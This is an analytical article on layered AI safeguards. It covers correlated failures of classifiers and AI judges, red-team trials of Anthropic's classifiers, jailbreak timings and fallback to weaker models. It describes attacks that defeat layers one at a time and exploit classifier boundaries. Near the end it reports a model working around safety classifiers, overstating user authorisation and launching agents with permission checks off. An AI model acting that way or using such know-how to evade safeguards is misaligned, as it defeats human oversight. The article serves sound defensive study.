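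Chance variation between attack runs could explain much of the rise from 47% to 57%, so the rise isn't clear evidence that attacks get through where layers meet. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between the layers. But requiring separate attacks to succeed on the same request makes a stack look safer than it is, even if its layers don't interact. Two runs against the unprotected model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%, a drop of seven points with no safeguard present. The gap between prediction and result was seven to nine points for the four pairs of layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked together.

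The evidence that safeguards interact is much clearer for harmless requests. The researchers tested 100 that resembled the harmful ones in form. The unprotected model refused 8. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused at least once. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the layers change what the model reads or writes, so the other layers receive different text than they did when tested alone. The stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests. It included redundant layers and would be a poor product, but the results show that testing safeguards separately can underestimate false positives as well as successful attacks.

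### Rules and AI judges

Safeguards that work in very different ways may do better. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang tested five checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database. One used 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI models acting as judges, three from one company and one from another. They assessed 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

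The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3% (7 actions), very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would predict an overlap of 1.1%, but they both missed the same 5.2% (29 actions). All six pairs of judges failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, while none of the four pairs combining a judge with the rules did.

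Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges come out at 1.32 layers, and the rules with one judge at 2.06. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rules with a judge 1.80 to 2.13.

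Yang does not call the rules and judges independent. Before collecting the final set of verdicts, he decided that a miss by one layer should change the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met that standard with enough certainty. For one pair, the data were compatible with a miss by one layer changing the odds of a miss by the other to anything from a third to ten times what they would otherwise be. All four pairs passed a looser test, but he rejected it because two judges that plainly failed together also passed.

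The rules were also much weaker outside the area they were written for. In a separate set of actions involving cloud services and login credentials, they missed 46 of the 87 dangerous ones. On risky code collected by another research team, every layer missed most cases, so each would be a poor safeguard even if it failed independently of the others. The failures of paired rules and judges fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

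Improving one layer may not improve the stack. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.4% to 10.0%, but it stopped none of the actions that any three of the judges had all missed.

None of these actions came from an adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, then look for wording that also misleads the judge. Yang's result therefore supports combining rules with a judge against ordinary mistakes and known kinds of misuse, but it is only a reason to test the combination against a determined attacker.

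### Models from different companies

Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to test whether using judges from different companies avoids shared errors. Its misses correlated with those of the other four judges at 0.27 to 0.44, and pairing it with any one of them was worth 1.31 to 1.43 independent layers, about the same as pairing two judges from one company. The DeepSeek judge's correlation with the rules was only 0.06.

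Other studies had similar results. Kim and colleagues found that when models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same answer most of the time. Goel and colleagues found that the more errors models share, the worse they are at overseeing one another. The first finding matters most when models vote, because matching wrong answers then count together. For a gate that only blocks or allows actions, two judges missing the same dangerous action is equally bad whatever reasons they give.

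Yang's data can't establish why the judges agree. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their excess joint failures, depending on how he measured it and counted misses. The rest could come from similar training, or from difficulty that his measures didn't capture. Using a second supplier may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping a check running when one supplier's service is down.

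### What the dispute is about

OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 also takes this approach. Their best argument is that no single method is reliable enough. The report's 2025 edition concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. A second layer can help even if it isn't fully independent of the first. Adding a judge to Yang's rules, for example, cut missed actions by about 90%.

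Leonard Dung and Florian Mai accept this argument in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and prefer several layers to a search for one perfect technique, but they question how much safety the layers add. They compare seven AI alignment techniques with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that many techniques share failure conditions.

One of these conditions is an unwillingness to accept slower or less capable models for the sake of safety. If safeguards have these effects, a company under pressure from competitors may drop several of them together, however different they are technically. Another is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could make several techniques stop working. Testing each technique on today's models would reveal neither problem. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard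 training methods together failed to remove a model's hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, so it identifies conditions that could defeat several techniques without measuring how often that would happen. It mainly covers training and design methods and leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, though they suggest that such different approaches could be promising additions to a layered defence. Their conclusion therefore doesn't directly apply to the classifiers that developers place around a finished model, although the measurements by Alotaibi and Ahmed and by Yang give similar reasons for caution about those classifiers.

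The two sides would choose different research. Under the product rule, a developer whose techniques each fail 10% of the time could improve any of them and expect a proportional gain. Dung and Mai would often prefer a less reliable technique that fails under different conditions. Yang's results support that preference when all the actions he tested are counted together. The rules missed slightly more dangerous actions than the judge did, but adding them to the judge helped much more than adding a second judge. That result also depended on how well the rules worked, since they missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions outside the cloud-services set but over half of those within it.

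### Layers that stay switched on

Both sets of measurements tested safeguards in a steady state. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, every layer kept the same settings and position throughout, and each attempt was a single request. A block ended the attempt, whereas in a staged fallback it would have passed the request to another model. The study therefore gives rates for the layers but no success rate for attacks during a handover.

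In Yang's checks, one judge could start a handover by sending an action to a human for review, and it did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if all 47 count as caught, and 9.8% if none do. The right figure depends on what a human reviewer would have decided, but the study didn't have one. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions.

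The study also included an unplanned switch between models. Yang had requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of its 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. Both models' misses were almost uncorrelated with those of the rules. However, these results describe each model separately, on different actions, and don't show whether the switch itself let anything through. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud-services set, compared with 32% in the set used to tune the rules. Without the log of which model answered, Yang would have attributed many of Opus 4.8's verdicts on the least familiar cases to Opus 5.

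## Red-team trials of layered classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to try to break its classifiers. These trials resemble real misuse more closely than a fixed set of test requests does, because participants can change their approach after every refusal.

Anthropic trained the first version, Constitutional Classifiers (2025), on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, although participants in a bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak. It also needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic developed the successor, published in January 2026, through a series of redesigns and had human red-teamers attack each one.

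### Harm that neither check could see

Cunningham and colleagues found harmful exchanges that got through the 2025 design at the boundary between its two classifiers. The first classified the request before a reply existed, and the second classified the reply without access to the request, so neither could detect harm that appeared only when the two were read together.

More training could not have closed this gap without blocking harmless users. Suppose a request and a reply are harmful together, but each is harmless when paired with almost anything else. Two separate checks can stop the harmful pair only if one always blocks the request or the other always blocks the reply. A single check that examines both together can block that pair without blocking anything else.

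### Three redesigns and their costs

Cunningham and colleagues tested every version in roughly the same way. Participants in a bounty programme tried to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI graders scored each answer against what a model without safeguards would have given, and an answer counted if it reached half that score. A jailbreak that worked on six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

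For comparison, the researchers first tested their own implementation of the old two-classifier design. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of the 13 yielded answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The system refused 0.073% of real users' requests.

The first redesign replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It needed no special training, because the existing request classifier worked well when it also received the reply. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, since a larger model now had to read every reply, but it refused only 0.038% of real requests. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One of them took 100 hours to find and produced answers to all eight questions. This version did at least as well with one external check as the old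 one did with two, so removing a boundary may have helped more than keeping a second layer would have.

The second redesign put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the larger one, as a cascade. It used 27.8% as much computing as the old pair and refused 0.036% of real requests. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, after an average of 33 hours each. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions.

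The cascade accounts for only part of the saving in compute. It used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but switching to a newer model for the second check had already cut compute threefold, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. The first check was a third the size of the second, but it had to process everything, so it accounted for 77% of the remaining compute. Anthropic therefore looked for a first check that needed less compute.

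Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an activation probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

The probe is harder to train than to run. It has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless passage, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token $t$ by

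$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, the probe pays almost no penalty for a low score during the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, because in use it would cut off the rest of the reply.

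On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as well as the large one, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its scores also agreed less with the large classifier's than the small classifier's did. A probe and a classifier together beat two classifiers, much as Yang found that fixed rules helped an AI judge more than a second judge did. However, none of these attacks were written to fool a probe, and the probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study looked strong until the attack adapted to it.

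The final design uses the probe as the first check on everything. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the two scores then jointly decide the outcome:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

An attack that fools only the classifier may still fail, because the probe's high score remains part of the total. But the classifier never runs if the attack keeps the probe's score low enough, which is the usual weakness of a cascade.

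This system used 3.5% as much computing as the old pair, or about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on 198,000 queries and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Exploiting it did not produce answers to all eight questions.

The final system flagged 0.05% of requests during a month of testing on real traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which is relative to the original system's 0.38%. The rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the researchers' own implementation of the old design, and both intermediate designs refused slightly fewer requests than the final system. Small differences between these rates may mean little, because Anthropic measured the earlier ones only in the first week after each system went live.

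### What so few vulnerabilities can prove

The trials produced only 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in total. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the counts.

| Safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
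| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap. Consider the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design and the two in the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of these 15 vulnerabilities would have had a probability of $q=226/(226+695)\approx0.245$ of turning up in the exchange classifier's trial. The probability that at most two would do so is

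$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}q^k(1-q)^{15-k}\approx0.25.$$

A gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore arise by chance about one time in four. Counting equally surprising results in the other direction raises that to about one time in two.

The same calculation gives about one in seven for the final system against the old design, and about one in two for the final system against the two-stage cascade. The trials therefore can't show that adding the probe made the cascade harder to break. The results are consistent with the probe making the cascade much cheaper to run without obviously weakening it.

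The case for reading request and reply together is stronger if we pool the three later systems, which all do this. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about one time in 22. A reader could object that we chose this grouping after seeing the results. All these calculations also treat each query as an independent attempt, but one skilled participant may send thousands of related queries and find several vulnerabilities with the same idea, so the real uncertainty is larger.

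Besides chance, another problem is that the trials differed in more than the safeguards. The old design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the first change of model had little effect, since earlier work had found that the classifiers mattered more than the model they protected. But the classifiers also came from newer models, which might have made them better regardless of how they were arranged.

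For the last two trials, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their scoring guides for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes should have helped the attackers and made the later systems look worse. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting a jailbreak that worked on only six questions. We can't tell which effect was larger.

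None of the paid participants in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage cascade, which had no probe, to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of known universal jailbreaks for the final system is therefore weaker evidence of its robustness than 1,736 hours of testing might suggest.

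During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even if the classifiers were perfect. They recommend testing the whole service end to end, because testing the classifiers alone would miss exchanges that never reached them.

### Attacks on one layer at a time

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that attacks aimed at one layer at a time succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against a pipeline that had resisted every ordinary attack on the same requests. The research came from FAR.AI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

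McKenzie and colleagues' first recommendation to designers is that refusals should have the same format and take the same time, whichever layer caused them. The 71% success rate depends on attackers knowing which layer blocked each failed attempt, which lets them defeat the layers one at a time. Uniform refusals should make attacks harder but not rule them out, because some attacks also succeeded in a test where the attackers lacked that information. A service that announces its switch to a fallback model can't fully follow this recommendation.

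They also advise developers to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from any that the public can obtain. Otherwise, an attacker could study a filter, or a very similar model, without sending any suspicious requests to the service. Finally, developers should test the assembled layers against attacks designed to get past several of them, because a pipeline that stops every ordinary attack may still fail against these.

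McKenzie and colleagues built their pipeline from open models, probably much smaller than those in commercial services, and trained its filters less extensively than Anthropic trains its own. A commercial service might therefore resist such attacks better. But they let their filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, while Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of all requests, so a real service has to filter much less strictly.

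### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found one for every system they tested. They needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, because a publicly known weakness still worked. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

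The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is large, but it measures only how long the protection lasted. Once the experts had a universal jailbreak, they extracted information nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. Against these attackers, the protection seems to have held for some hours and then mostly disappeared, rather than weakening gradually. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

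More recently, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

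Results for the next model were similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports several rounds in which the institute attacked the safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Its experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see the classifiers' verdicts immediately. Real attackers lack this access, so they would probably need longer. These times also can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, because developers protect some subjects much better than others.

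OpenAI argues that a jailbreak that works once should not be enough for a serious cyberattack, which takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would need rapidly increasing effort. If each step carried an independent 10% risk of a block, for example, only about one attempt in 200 would get through 50 steps. But the steps aren't independent with a universal jailbreak, since whatever worked on one step will probably work on the next. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason, and some of those the institute found did allow long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing software to exploit them.

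Safeguards can also fail partially, as OpenAI found in its own testing. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions each. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off and 10% with the safeguards running. After further repairs, the figure for this attack fell to 0%, but that result is little evidence about attacks OpenAI hadn't yet found.

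The same document reports how often OpenAI's monitors flagged high-risk activity in a deliberately difficult test. On cybersecurity, they flagged 74.9% at the prompt, 79.8% at the model's output, and 80.6% overall. If these rates refer to the same conversations, as the higher overall figure suggests, two independent checks would have caught about 95% between them, but the overall rate was barely higher than that of the output check alone. On biology, the rates were 87.7%, 89.7% and 94.8%, where independent checks would have caught about 99%. Adding a second check helped more on biology, but the two checks still seem to have missed many of the same cases.

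The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on the provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a red-teamer says the latest models take about 30 minutes for some providers and five hours for others. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or for Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers of the kind Anthropic tested, and put the cost for those two models above $14,200.

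The UK institute had already broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards several times when FAR.AI published this result. OpenAI had repaired the reported jailbreaks by then, but the difference is probably due more to the attackers, since FAR.AI used a basic set of known techniques and the institute's experts developed their own with inside information. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". It also points out that someone refused by one model can try another, so a well-protected model delays them only if less protected models can't do the task.

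The time needed to find a jailbreak may also overstate the protection, because the finder can share it. As in the Logjam attack, most of the effort is needed only once. One expert may take several hours to find a universal jailbreak, but other people might then use it in minutes until the developer notices. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques spread, the price of computing will be a better measure of the protection than an expert's time.

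Developers are also strengthening the layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favor the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacking models generated its fixed test prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Astra's better results against attackers that adapted over several turns, including some unlike those in its training, are more convincing. The gains may not carry over to later models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as having seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in two later models, which led the company to change where those models refuse high-risk requests.

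### Jailbroken models that give worse answers

A jailbreak can succeed and still leave the attacker with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it answered 32.3% correctly under one jailbreaking approach and 49% under another.

The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first approach removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Someone trying to make a weapon would get many wrong answers and might not be able to tell which ones were wrong. The classifiers provided this partial protection indirectly, by forcing the attacker to use an awkward method that made the model less accurate.

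Cunningham and colleagues do not treat this as a dependable layer. They call the difference between the two scores concerning because it suggests attackers could find methods that evade the safeguards and preserve more of the model's ability. Neither approach they tested relied on replies whose meaning depended on the request, so the scores don't show how much ability survives an attack that exploits the gap between the old classifiers.

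Their concern seems justified, at least for hacking. OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CyberGym only from 83.6% to 83.0% when nothing blocked it, and the jailbreaks the UK institute found also appeared to preserve the model's abilities. The model, tests and attacks all differed from Anthropic's, so we can't conclude that the penalty has shrunk over time. But a developer who counted on jailbreaks making the model incompetent would have had almost no protection against those attacks.

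## Deployed AI systems that switch to a weaker model

A developer can't count on a jailbreak to make a model's answers worse, but it can pass suspicious requests to a weaker model. Anthropic has done this since it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but when its classifiers flag a request on certain subjects, a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus line answers instead.

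### Which model takes over

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only fallback model and took over every flagged request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Distillation means training another model on Claude's replies, which can copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards. By October 2026, the fallback model depended on both the main model and the subject of the request.

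| Main model and date | Cybersecurity | Biology | Building advanced language models | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Hidden limits, no switch | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, October | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | Accounts differ |
| Opus 5, October | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Refusal |
| Opus 5.5, October | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Refusal |

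Anthropic released the next version on 9 November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new version still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

Anthropic's guides are inconsistent about how Fable handles distillation. In October, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed distillation among the subjects that cause a switch, but named fallback models only for biology and cybersecurity. In November, the developer guide *Refusals and fallback* stated that a request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning has no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands.

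Anthropic chooses each fallback based on the models' abilities. Opus 5 is stronger than Opus 4.8 overall but, in Anthropic's assessment, can't match Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so it can take over Fable 5's biology questions. It can't take over cybersecurity requests, because its own flagged ones already go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 its fallback.

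Under these rules, one conversation could switch to a weaker model twice. A toxicology question might move it from Fable 5 to Opus 5, where it would stay. If the user then asked for help with penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses), Opus 5's classifiers could pass the conversation to Opus 4.8.

The fallback model has also become more capable. In June, Opus 4.8 answered flagged biology questions, but by 7 August, Opus 5 was answering them. This helps a physician who asks about a toxin, but it also narrows the gap between the main model and its fallback.

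Switching to a weaker model withholds nothing when the weaker model can do the same task. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it made the breach look minor. But the result also means that switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would not have withheld anything in the Amazon report.

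The switch should matter more on harder tasks, but the published scores don't measure how much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. On a protein design test, the scores were 85.1% and 82.6%. These gaps are fairly small, but Fable switches to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and the comparison has no scores for either.

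### What the weaker model receives

If a classifier blocks a request before the main model has written anything, the service sends the same request to the fallback model in the same conversation. The reply includes the name of the model that wrote it.

When a block occurs partway through a reply, the handover depends on how the program displays replies. Many programs stream them, showing the text as the model writes it, so the user has already read the beginning. In that case, the service keeps that text, marks where the first model stopped, and has the fallback model continue from there. If the program was waiting for the complete reply, the service leaves out the unfinished text, and the fallback model answers without seeing it.

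In the streaming case, the weaker model receives only the text of the unfinished reply, without the main model's reasoning or any unfinished instructions to outside tools. Reasoning from earlier in the conversation is usually lost too. For example, only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 recorded, so the service drops it when switching to an Opus model. Continuing the reply without this reasoning may make the answer worse, but it also keeps the stronger model's plan from the weaker one, which matters if the request really was harmful.

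In the streaming handover, Anthropic also lets developers give the fallback model, Opus 4.8, a partly written reply to continue after a block. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) explains that Opus 4.8 doesn't normally accept partly written replies. Safety tests of Opus 4.8 on its own would probably not include this case, so they can't establish how the model behaves in it.

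Developers can now see the switch more easily. In June, a program that streamed the reply received no marker if the block came before any text. By November, the marker was the first item in the reply.

### How long the switch lasts

In Anthropic's apps, the switch lasts until the user reverses it. Switching back may immediately trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to rewrite the message or send it to a weaker model.

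When software calls the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), the service records a switch to the fallback model and sends later requests in the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that the classifiers would probably block again, but it doesn't guarantee that the switch will last, and the service may try the main model again at any time.

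These later replies have no marker, because no model declined a request on those turns. Only the usage record shows which model answered. A developer who counted markers would count the initial switch but none of the later replies from the weaker model.

A count of switches also understates how much a false positive affects the user. If a classifier wrongly flags the second message in a conversation of twenty, and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model writes the remaining nineteen replies, even though most of the questions may have nothing to do with the flagged subject.

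### Agents that switch separately

A person chatting with Claude talks to one model at a time, but a large programming job may involve many agents, each a copy of the model working on its own part. When a classifier blocks one agent's request, only that agent moves to the fallback model, and the others stay on Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues warn developers not to assume that one agent's switch applies to the whole session.

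A single job can therefore run on both models at once. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents, so the final product may combine work from both models. To find out which model did which part, the developer has to keep a record for every request. Each agent also needs its own fallback settings, because the main request's settings don't carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs. An agent without them gets a refusal.

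Agents may also try to finish a task despite a block. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched further agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This figure covers the more permissive model used inside the company, so it doesn't give a rate for Fable's public service.

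### When no model answers

Several things can prevent a switch. The table gives the rules for API users as they stood in November.

| Situation after a request arrives | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks it and the developer has not set up fallback | Refusal |
| The subject has no recommended fallback | Refusal |
| The fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit | Refusal that names a model to try directly |
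| Every model in the developer's list declines | The last model's refusal |
| The request belongs to a batch for later processing | Refusal, which the developer can resubmit |
| A fallback model that the developer chose can't handle a feature of the request | Usually an error before any model runs |
| The main model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit | Error, with no switch |

All of these cases fail closed. Developers can choose up to three fallback models, but only from those Anthropic permits for each main model. This makes it easier for Anthropic to test every model a request can reach, although a developer's own program can still send a refused request elsewhere.

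Anthropic's service, in the last row, switches models only when a classifier blocks a request. An overload or network fault can interrupt the service, but it won't move a user to another model. This avoids the mistake browser makers made with TLS, when any failed connection could cause a step down.

The API returns a refusal as a successful response, so developers who monitor only errors will miss it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback replies separately and setting an alert for when the two counts diverge. It also warns developers to check retry buttons and background tasks, which often build their own requests and omit the fallback settings. Omitting these settings makes the service less reliable but doesn't make it less safe.

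The rules cover what happens after a classifier blocks something, but not what the service does if the classifier stops working. In that situation, Anthropic's contractor chats continued without a filter.

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. In June, a request was free if a classifier blocked it before the model wrote anything. By September, Anthropic charged for such requests if they concerned biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It chose these subjects because its false positive rates were lowest there. Cybersecurity blocks remained free, which suggests that more of them hit harmless requests. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so the charge can deter only people who send very large numbers of requests.

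### Ground that an attacker may take

Anthropic also blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin. This margin is the part of its design most like the German outpost zone of 1917, because an attacker whose jailbreak gets a little way past the classifier gains only answers that Anthropic would have been content to give.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and Anthropic wants to stop everything above 70. If it blocks from 65 upwards, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points frees all requests that scored between 65 and 85, many of them dangerous. If it blocks from 40 upwards, the same jailbreak frees those between 40 and 60, none of which are. In general, let the classifier block above a threshold $\tau$, let dangerous requests begin at $h$, and let the jailbreak lower scores by $\delta$. The attacker gains nothing dangerous as long as

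$$\delta \le h-\tau,$$

and the right-hand side is the width of the safety margin.

This simplification assumes that a jailbreak lowers all scores equally. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which enter the margin; narrow harmful ones, which reach one specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. A wider margin should help against minor jailbreaks, but it can do little about a method that makes even the most dangerous request look harmless.

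Anthropic has published which cybersecurity activities it wants to block. Its classifiers should stop all prohibited uses, such as ransomware. They should also stop high-risk activities that professionals and criminals share, such as developing exploits, until Anthropic can better restrict them to people it has reason to trust. Anthropic allows many low-risk activities, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but it still blocks a large fraction of them, and these blocks make up much of the margin. Ordinary debugging and installing security updates should get through, so a block there is probably a false positive.

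Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would gain an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. The margin may therefore need to move as other models improve, even if Fable doesn't change.

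According to Anthropic, the jailbreak in the Amazon report reached only the safety margin, where the design expects some attacks to succeed. The breach still led to the suspension of the whole service. Anthropic didn't accept the loss either, and retrained the classifier to restore the margin. The German army had the same trouble deciding whether its outposts should yield or hold. A safety margin can absorb an attack only if both the developer and the government can tolerate losing part of it.

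### What false positives cost

At launch, the classifiers caused a switch in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a session may contain many requests. If every session had twenty requests, each with the same independent chance of a block, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is about five times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final research system. We might expect a higher rate from a deliberately wide margin, but the comparison depends heavily on the assumed number of requests per session.

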